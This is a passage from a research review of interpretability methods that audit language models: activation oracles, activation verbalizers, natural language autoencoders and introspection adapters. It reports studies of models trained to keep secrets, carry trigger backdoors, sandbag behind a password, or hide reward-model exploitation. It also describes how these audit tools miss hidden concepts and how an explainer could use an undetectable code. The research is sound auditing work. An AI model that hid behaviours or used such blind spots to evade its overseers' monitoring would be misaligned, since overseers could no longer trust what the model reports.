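The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had been separately trained to hide information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The researchers prompted each model to reveal its word, copied the activations from that prompt and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a version of Llama-3.3-70B that followed hidden instructions written in code, it recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. For other Gemma models that had learned to assume the user was a particular gender, the oracle identified that gender about 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

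The secret-word result is good evidence that an oracle can get information from activations. The oracle was ordinary Gemma with an adapter, and had not been trained on activations from the secret-keeping models. Its weights therefore held no information about which word each model was hiding, and the prompt gave no clue. However, the test doesn't show that the part of the activation the oracle used also causes the model's hints.

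Another test used models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, with ordinary conversations mixed into the training data. Karvonen and colleagues gave the target a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's, and gave the oracle the difference. GPT-5 then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the retraining had been about. The average grade was 2 out of 5, the same as for an existing method that needed tuning for each task. A 2 meant that the audit had identified the topic but missed that the advice was harmful. A higher grade may not have been possible, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic.

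The oracles were much weaker at recovering invented biographies that researchers had trained into a model. Given only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", oracles for the open-weight models named the right detail, such as a favourite food or sport, about 14% of the time, and the Claude oracle did so 35% of the time. The retrained models were right over 80% of the time when asked directly. Part of this gap may be due to the models rather than the oracles, since the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

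Oracles rarely express doubt because their training doesn't teach them to. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes many of their answers as too vague to prove wrong. Karvonen and colleagues tested each oracle only on activations from its own base model and retrained versions of that model, so their results can't show whether an oracle built from a different model would do worse.

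### Introspective coupling

Li and colleagues' explanations describe a fixed target model, so training the explainer doesn't change the behaviour being explained. When a model is trained to explain its own behaviour, training can change that behaviour and make labels made before training false.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens in this case. They ran Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and turned the results into explanations of how the answer changed. They then trained the model on those explanations, with a penalty for changing its answers:

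L = −log p(explanation) + λ KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The penalty slowed the drift but did not stop it. For example, if the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, the training label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model answers B in both cases after training, the correct explanation of its current behaviour is that removing the hint would not change the answer, but it was never trained on that label for this example.

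The explanations mostly followed the trained model's current behaviour, an effect Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. On new questions, they matched the trained model's behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5%. Where the two behaviours required different explanations, they matched the current behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's posts on Reddit, where the removable text was an instruction about how to read the post. It was 63% for refusals, where the removable text described the user, for example as a sex-education teacher.

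To check whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a new copy of the original Qwen on correct explanations of that behaviour. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, nearly ten points less than the trained model explained itself, even though the trained model had learned from out-of-date labels.

A further test gave the model behaviour that it could not have had before. During the explanation training, the researchers also taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences, without explanations. It later explained its behaviour on those questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions did no better than chance.

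We would expect these results if the model learned a procedure instead of a list of facts about its former self. To explain the effect of a hint, it could compute the answer it would give without the hint and compare that with its answer to the question with the hint. Its explanations would then match its current behaviour, even as that behaviour changed. This procedure would also explain Qwen's large lead at hint removal in the earlier experiments.

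Guo and colleagues looked for signs that the model's answers and explanations share internal computation. They copied activations between pairs of questions, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original. So the layers and tokens that matter for the answer with the hint also matter for the explanation. The explanation also depends on the answer without the hint, but the evidence for shared computation was weaker there. The correlation appeared in only one of the two copying directions, and the effects were about half as large.

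### When coupling fails

Without the penalty, explanations instead matched the original model better than the current one. The model's answers also drifted much further. By the end of training, the original and current models gave the same answers both with and without the hint on only about 54% of examples, compared with 86% when the penalty was on. A very small penalty (λ around 0.005) was enough to restore coupling.

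Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling requires the labels to stay mostly true of the model while it trains. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were randomly wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither the current nor the original model well.

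That threshold does not always hold. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were true of the original Qwen only 53% of the time. The trained model's explanations still matched its own behaviour best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's labels differ systematically from Qwen's. The threshold experiment instead used random wrong labels and a higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate in the main experiment made the model drift further from its labels, yet the advantage for current behaviour grew. Guo and colleagues count this as evidence against their explanation and leave the cause unexplained.

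The main experiments trained all of Qwen's weights. With a LoRA, the outcome depended on rank. On the hint task, there was no coupling at ranks of 80 or below. Coupling appeared at rank 96 and increased with rank up to 256, the highest tested. The LoRA's behaviour drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift can't explain the lack of coupling in small adapters. A rank-96 LoRA has twelve times as many trainable parameters as one with the more typical rank of 8. A rank-128 LoRA on the larger Qwen3-32B also produced coupling.

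For a frozen backbone, coupling can be a disadvantage. Suppose the backbone follows a misleading hint but ignores it when the adapter is on. The coupled explanation would be that the hint makes no difference, which is true of the adapted model but not of the backbone. Someone who switches on the adapter only to ask about the backbone's earlier answer needs either an explanation that matches the backbone's original behaviour or an adapter that rarely changes that behaviour.

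## Do activation descriptions come from the backbone or from the explainer?

When GPT-J named a company's CEO from an inserted activation, the name could have come from the activation or from what GPT-J had learned in training. The same doubt applies to every verbalizer, because each is a language model that learned many facts in training. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used three controls to separate these possibilities. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

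### Latent interpretation tuning

The controls cover two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model with no extra training. Latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, trains the copy to answer questions about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt built its dataset, LatentQA, which also supplied some of the training questions for activation oracles. The activations in each example come from a conversation in which a model follows a known instruction, such as to present logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics. They are paired with a question about the model's behaviour and an answer based on the instruction.

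LIT takes the activations of every token at layer 15, inserts them at the verbalizer's first layer, and adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make the correct answer more likely. The verbalizer sees the question but not the original text. The answers follow from an instruction that the model had read, so a verbalizer could do well in training by recovering the text and ignoring everything else in the activations.

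### Answering from the text alone

Earlier work tested both methods on factual questions in six categories, such as the currency of a country, the sport an athlete plays and the company behind a product. The target model reads a text that mentions the athlete or product, and the verbalizer must supply the fact. Millicent Li and colleagues repeated these tests using copies of one model as both target and verbalizer. They then gave that model the text and the question without any activations. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared in its first 20 tokens.

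| Average accuracy over six categories | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question, one for each layer where the activation could be inserted. Its score is also unstable, and rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same Llama test in sequence instead of in parallel.

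The tie between LIT and the text-only model on Llama depends on giving every category equal weight. Two thirds of the questions are about athletes, and LIT did better on those, scoring 0.84 against 0.76 at naming the sport. Weighting by the number of questions would put LIT ahead by about 0.71 to 0.66. That lead would still be poor evidence of privileged information, because LIT is trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chatbot can use up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer.

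A high score on these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer learned anything from the target beyond the text. The text-only result also doesn't prove that LIT learned nothing more, because the text-only model has the same weights as the target. It can reach the same conclusions from the text, so it would match LIT even if LIT were reading those conclusions from the target.

### Recovering the text from the activations

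The verbalizer never sees the text the target read, so it can rely on that text only if the activations preserve it. To test whether they do, Millicent Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the target's input from its layer-15 activations. Given the activations of every token, these models reproduced the text almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences.

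With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. The recovered sentences had the right structure but the wrong details. One gave the date of a United States release as September 23, 2003 instead of May 2, 2003, and another had a team moving to the Emirates Stadium instead of Pizza Hut Park.

The researchers then had ordinary Llama answer the factual questions from the recovered text. It averaged 0.64 with text recovered from all the activations, the same as LIT, and about 0.31 with text recovered from a single activation. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with its many attempts, but only about 0.10 with one attempt from the same layer.

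All of LIT's results on this benchmark could therefore have come from the target's input text. One answer seems to have come from there. When asked for paella's country of origin, LIT replied "the Balearic Islands", a phrase from the input. But the experiment shows only that LIT could have worked this way. The inversion models were trained on millions of examples of text recovery, whereas LIT was not trained to recover text, so it may have reached similar scores in another way.

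### Giving the two models different knowledge

As long as the target and the verbalizer know the same facts, nobody can tell whose knowledge an answer reflects. For the third control, Millicent Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude and GPT-4o wrote about 500 biographies and interviews for each person, and the researchers trained target models on them. There were three versions of the data:

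1. The attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
2. The attributes are shuffled. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
3. Everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The verbalizers were not trained on any of these people. Each target received a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of". The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

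| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the first version and 3% in the second. If LIT's answers came from what the target had learned, shuffling should have made little difference, because the target had just as many texts to learn the shuffled facts from. When given activations from the shuffled target, the verbalizer gave answers that matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. For Mohammad Aziz, this would mean answering "Pakistan" about a model that had learned "France". Patchscopes got most of its 12% from sports and board games, which have few likely answers, and the researchers attributed this to lucky guesses over many attempts.

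The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The target could recall most of the made-up facts when prompted for them, so they were in its weights. But reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require the model to retrieve a favourite drink, so the activations may not have contained one. In that case even a perfect verbalizer couldn't name the drink, though its answer should indicate that the information is missing. The secret-word test of Karvonen and colleagues largely avoids this problem, because the prompt asked each model about its secret. Their oracles partly succeeded, which shows that verbalizers can sometimes report facts they hadn't already learned.

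Millicent Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the made-up world too, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They tested it on two targets, one that had learned about this world and one that had not.

| Target trained on the made-up world | Verbalizer trained on it | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 24% |
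| No | Yes | 37% | 27% |

The first row comes from the original 72 people. In the last row, the target had no information about the made-up world, so a verbalizer that reported only information from the target would have scored zero. Both methods did about as well as with the target that had the facts. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that descriptions can come from the verbalizer.

The researchers conclude that a verbalizer may need the same knowledge as its target to describe it correctly. The second row supports this less clearly than they suggest. They tested on people left out of the verbalizer's training, so it could not have memorised those people's tastes, but it could have learned which foods and sports exist in the made-up world. Guessing from a list of ten or fewer options would be right at least a tenth of the time, and more often if some answers were common or the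 method had several attempts. A simple probe trained on the target's activations averaged 25%, about the same as LIT.

A verbalizer that can't read an activation may still give a confident answer. When the researchers trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, it averaged only 0.08 on the six factual categories, possibly because they had not trained it well enough. For the paella text's activations, its answer was that the dish came from Japan.

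### When an oracle leaves a concept out

An explainer can also omit information that the activation contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. They then trained activation oracles on activations from these models, and another oracle on activations from the original Qwen.

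Surprisingly, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model was the worst at finding "leaf". The table shows how often each oracle named the secret word of a model that gave hints and was further trained only on the secret-word game. The last column also counts words closely associated with the secret word.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
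| The original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The original Qwen's oracle could read the word from these activations, so they did encode it. Bersia and Gaintseva also report that a probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, and that the suppression arose in those oracles' middle to late layers. With models trained to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

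A likely cause is that the secret was present in all of an oracle's training activations, whatever the question. Because it never helped the oracle choose between answers, the oracle could learn to ignore it. An oracle that starts from the weights of the secret-keeping model may also inherit that model's training not to say the word.

This is a particular risk for adapters on a frozen backbone, because researchers usually train them on that backbone's own activations. For example, such an adapter could learn to leave out a hidden loyalty that affects every conversation. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the backbone does not represent it. An oracle trained on an earlier version of the model would be a useful comparison where one exists.

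### Rebuilding the activation from its description

All of these verbalizers learn from labels or, like Patchscopes, have no training at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the labels with a test. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. A second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average squared error of the result:

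L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report its success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A generic description that fits every activation would therefore earn nothing.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, and the reconstructor as a copy of the target's layers up to the one that h comes from. Training then has two stages:

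1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and writes what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. For the three Claude models in the study, FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

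This is far from a small adapter. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. But the test doesn't depend on how a description was produced, so it could also be used on a small adapter's descriptions. For example, the one-vector adapter of Pepper and colleagues gives different descriptions at different input scales, and a reconstructor could pick the one from which it best rebuilds the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a trained reconstructor worked almost as well on plain English from other sources as on its partner explainer's descriptions, which suggests that this approach could work. Each backbone would still need its own trained reconstructor, perhaps a LoRA.

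Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to test whether descriptions are related to behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Descriptions of its activations mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at one token. Odd answers became more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. The setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Claude's public interface. But the edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the increase can't come from promoting a word in the description.

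A description may still come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training. The model had also learned to exploit the biases described in the documents and to conceal this. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so it had the same knowledge in its weights.

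There is some evidence that the activations mattered too. Autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but did not produce the reward-model terms. If the knowledge came only from the verbalizer's starting weights, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The descriptions often include false claims about the target's input text, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not mention.

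A false detail like this can still improve the reconstruction. The name of the chronicle is associated with Korean dynastic history, which is the text's actual subject, so including it moves the rebuilt vector in the right direction. The training objective rewards that improvement and does not separately penalise the false detail. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction error rose most for true claims, less for false claims related to the text, and least for unrelated false claims. These differences were too noisy to reliably judge any single claim. The researchers place more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since those were more likely to be true.

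A verbalizer and its reconstructor could also agree on a code. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect such a change. If AV is the verbalizer and σ is any reversible relabelling of its descriptions, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The rebuilt vectors are identical, so the scores are too, but the relabelled descriptions would mislead a reader. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean.

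The proof shows that such codes are possible, but in practice they seem to be a small part of the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. They attribute this to the first stage of training, which teaches the verbalizer to write readable summaries. In early experiments without that stage, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as FVE rose.

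That first stage has a lasting effect on whether the descriptions are true. Denamganaï cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers deliberately started an autoencoder from implausible descriptions. After training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal start, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Reinforcement learning improved the normal autoencoder's reconstructions but lowered its plausibility from 21% to 7.6%. A few correct elements, such as the last word of the text, may be enough for a good reconstruction even when most of the description is wrong.

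### Telling a true account from a close rival

Descriptions with many false details could still be useful if they helped a reader distinguish true statements about the model from false ones. Denamganaï tested this with the publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using just under a hundred conversations for each. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by altering one or two claims, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model read the autoencoder's description and tried to pick the true account.

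The false versions can contain clues of their own, so the analysis also measured how well the judge did with a description from a different conversation. It then calculated how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covered:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 26%. The judge gained almost 100% when it read the conversation itself. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, it scored 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions. The descriptions were therefore good enough to identify a conversation but of little use for checking a specific claim about it.

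Some of this failure may come from the activation. Each description covered a single token near the end of the conversation, and a linear probe on the same activation gained only 17%. The details may have been missing from that activation, or present in a form the probe could not extract. The near-perfect result from the conversation is also partly due to the test's design, because the test kept only false versions that another judge had rejected after reading the conversation.

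A second experiment used a fact that could not be determined from the conversation, where a description of internal states would be most valuable. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, so Denamganaï ran each question without the hint to tell them apart.

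A linear probe predicted from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. Hints that changed an answer usually pointed to wrong options, so a probe could do this by detecting whether the hinted option was wrong. That shortcut fails on MMLU questions that Qwen would have got wrong anyway, and the probe's AUC on those was 0.84.

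None of the more than 1,000 descriptions mentioned a hint, and no method that relied on them gained more than 8%. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, but its only instruction was "Describe this text". A direct question about the hint might have revealed more. Denamganaï also took activations only from just before each answer, so descriptions of earlier tokens, such as those in the hint, might have mentioned the hint.

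## Introspection adapters that make fine-tuned models report what they learned

An activation verbalizer describes what a model is doing with one text, and much of the description can come from the text itself. An introspection adapter has the more general task of reporting a habit the model picked up in fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune many copies of a backbone to behave in different ways, attach the same adapter to each copy, and ask every copy the same questions. The adapter therefore can't get the answer from the input text. However, a correct report may still not come from the part of the model that causes the behaviour.

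### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach as Diff Interpretation Tuning, where the "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In the first experiment, the researchers trained 4,760 rank-1 LoRAs, each of which made the backbone bring up a particular topic only when the prompt contained a trigger. One model worked basketball into its answers if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers then trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these models to answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?" They tested it on the other 100 models without using the triggers.

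They trained a second set of models on invented news stories. Each model learned from 100 stories about the same event, and a separate adapter learned to supply the headline. Another language model graded the adapters' answers from 1 (hardly related to the right answer) to 5 (nearly identical). These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| | Models with a hidden topic | Models trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
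| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter did very well on its own kind of model but was almost useless on the other kind. Goel and colleagues blame this on training sets that were small and lacked variety.

They also trained an adapter to name the three digits of the trigger instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five backbones. They suggest that recognising a trigger may be much easier than producing it. For example, a program can check a password against a scrambled copy without containing anything that would reveal the password.

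Unlike the topic, the digits appear in the user's messages, while fine-tuning teaches the model to write the replies. Fine-tuning on replies about basketball might leave basketball slightly more active in the model even when the trigger is absent, and an adapter could learn to amplify this trace. The report would then be accurate, but it would depend on a by-product of training and not on the mechanism that responds to the trigger.

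### Training one adapter on hundreds of models

Shenoy and colleagues applied the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. Most of their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, and they made models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times of day |
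| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks mixed in |
| Hidden underperformance | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

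The adapter for most of the tests used the first six categories. Training has three steps:

1. **Implant the behaviours.** For most categories, the researchers instruct a model to behave in a certain way and use another model to discard answers that don't show the behaviour. A LoRA, Δᵢ, then learns from the remaining answers with the instruction removed. Because the researchers chose the behaviour, they know the correct report, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
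2. **Train the shared adapter.** The backbone M and every Δᵢ stay frozen. The adapter A learns to make each model give its own correct report, yᵢ, in reply to general questions x about unusual or harmful tendencies:

   L(A) = −log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

The loss is averaged over all the models, with about 100 questions for each.
3. **Train on preference pairs.** The researchers leave a tenth of the behaviours out of the second step. They collect the adapter's reports on models with these behaviours, and a language model scores each report from 1 to 10. Each pair has a report y⁺ that scored at least 7 and a report y⁻ that scored at least two points lower. The researchers also add the true description with a score of 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviours with a score of 1.

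The third step uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, whose standard loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability that the current adapter gives a report, p₀ is the probability before this step, and β is a constant. If the model that introduces spelling errors sometimes reports that it plays down fire risks, DPO directly penalises that wrong report as well as making the right one more likely, whereas the second step only makes the right words more likely. Using new behaviours for this step makes sense because the adapter has already learned the right answers for the others, so its typical mistakes will mostly show up on models it hasn't seen.

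DPO increased the share of answers that described the right behaviour, especially on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that DPO works by suppressing invented reports. But the share of correct answers is measured only on models that have a behaviour to report, so it doesn't show how often the adapter produces an invented report for a model that has none.

The researchers also tried to remove superficial clues. They rewrote answers that stated a rule of thumb outright, added examples that paired the wrong trigger with a normal reply, and mixed ordinary conversations into several categories. These steps make it harder for the adapter to succeed by picking up a phrase the model repeats everywhere, but traces of the training topic may remain.

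### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench is a harder test because Sheshadri and colleagues trained its 56 models not to reveal their behaviours. In the standard procedure, a language model acting as an investigator questions the target with the help of an auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. Over 16 runs per model, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, which did not read the model's internals. With an activation oracle, the best earlier tool that did read them, it succeeded 44% of the time.

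A lead of six points amounts to three or four of the 56 models, and those models share only 14 behaviours, so a different selection could easily change the lead. The 59% also depends on the investigator's skill at questioning the model and on the ten guesses allowed. When Shenoy and colleagues put a fixed set of questions to each model with the adapter on, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct report. Their grading instructions were lenient about details. For example, if a model withholds information from people who might harm animals, a report that it brings up animal welfare in every conversation counts as correct.

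The lead dates from April 2026. *LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take a LoRA's weights as input and answer questions about them, and it reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. The models can also describe some triggers, at least when the trigger is a meaningful condition rather than an arbitrary code.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models in which covert fine-tuning that a check of the training data might miss had weakened refusals of harmful requests. Another model condensed the adapter's reports on each of them into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The reports described the loss of refusals but not how the attack worked. One successful list correctly included uncritical compliance with users' requests, but it also included playing down medical emergencies, which the researchers call a common hallucination of the adapter. An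 auditor who didn't know the answer would have to investigate all five guesses.

### A hidden aim and hidden underperformance

Most of the models used to train the adapter had one behaviour each. Shenoy and colleagues also tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B with 52 behaviours, all of which serve the aim of getting a high score from a reward model. This version had been trained to conceal this, like the model that Dietz and colleagues audited. Over 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the behaviours with the adapter on and 2 with it off, but it never reported the central aim. One of the 16 was a behaviour the model had generalised to without direct training.

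The adapter had learned mainly from descriptions of individual habits, so it had little training in working out why a model has several habits at once. The count of 16 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 52 behaviours the adapter would attribute to ordinary Llama. Some matches could be due to chance, since there were 100 answers and each could match any of the 52 behaviours.

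Another test used two models that the UK AI Security Institute had made for an exercise in detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter trained partly on their own sandbagging models. Its reports got the details wrong, typically describing a model that would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user supplied a password. The adapter's training models behaved that way, but the models under test did not. The researchers therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance as a detection. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of responses from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

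Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, asks it one question with the adapter on, and gets a report that it is. If the two rates apply to this model, the probability becomes

(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 0.033 / 0.175 ≈ 19%

The report roughly doubles the probability that the model is sandbagging, but the model is still much more likely not to be. A response without such a claim would lower the probability only to about 8%.

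Asking more questions adds limited evidence because whatever caused one false report will probably cause others from the same model and adapter. If the answers were independent, five reports in a row would raise the probability to about 82%. The auditor could instead compare the model's overall rate of such reports with the individual rates for many models that do not sandbag. This would show how often such models reach 33%, which can't be worked out from their 15.8% average.

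Shenoy and colleagues warn that their comparison set was limited and included no benign Llama models. The sandbagging models might also share an incidental feature, such as response style, with the adapter's training models, and that feature might prompt the claim. They therefore do not conclude that the adapter definitely detects sandbagging.

### Larger models and more varied training

Shenoy and colleagues attribute their improvement over Diff Interpretation Tuning mainly to larger models. They trained adapters for three Qwen3 models on the same five categories, without DPO, and tested them on new behaviours from those categories. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size, so the rise was not simply due to larger models being more likely to describe themselves.

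More varied training also helped, although less on the unfamiliar models in AuditBench. With Qwen3-14B, going from one category of training models to seven raised the share of correct reports on new behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The number of models in each category mattered much less. When the researchers trained Llama adapters on only 40% of the behaviours in every category, performance on AuditBench did not fall.

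An adapter can also do well in training by memorising its training models. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B quickly memorised all 520 of its training models. Its performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 training steps, when it had seen each model around 18 times, and then declined slightly.

They reduced this problem by creating new training models through averaging:

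merged model = ½ × model A + ½ × model B

Two models fine-tuned from the same backbone can usually be merged without losing either behaviour. Another language model combines the two correct reports into one, and the models need no further fine-tuning. When three quarters of the training examples used merged models, the share of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points for the AuditBench group that was hardest to audit, where the ordinary adapter had also barely helped. Boëlle and colleagues point out that merging recombines existing behaviours but can't supply new ones.

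In all these tests, the backbone used to train the adapter did not have the behaviour to be reported. Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviours that the backbone already had. They used two AuditBench models, one that gives Anthropic researchers overly positive feedback and one that cheats on programming tests, as backbones for new sets of fine-tuned models, and trained an adapter on each set. The adapters reported the original behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added after adapter training.

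The lower rates resemble the result of Bersia and Gaintseva, whose activation oracles often omitted a secret that was present throughout their training. But the rates stayed above zero, so the adapters had learned something about reporting behaviour that also applied to the backbone itself.

### Reports of behaviours that the model does not have

Every model in the adapter's standard training set had a behaviour to describe, so the adapter never saw a case in which the right answer was that there was nothing to report. This may be why it attributes behaviours from its training to the original, unaltered Llama, where Shenoy and colleagues say the problem is especially pronounced. In a separate experiment, they added yes-or-no questions to the training, including whether the model had a particular behaviour. The adapter learned to answer more than 90% of those correctly. If that accuracy holds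 for unfamiliar models, an auditor could use such questions to check an open-ended report.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested a released adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the model's fine-tuned behaviour. The hit rate was 100% for a model that inserted French phrases into its replies and 0% for one that switched to French entirely. At least 99% of the second model's answers described a behaviour it did not have. Across all eight models, 59% of answers did so. Such answers were also common from a control model fine-tuned only on ordinary human-written replies.

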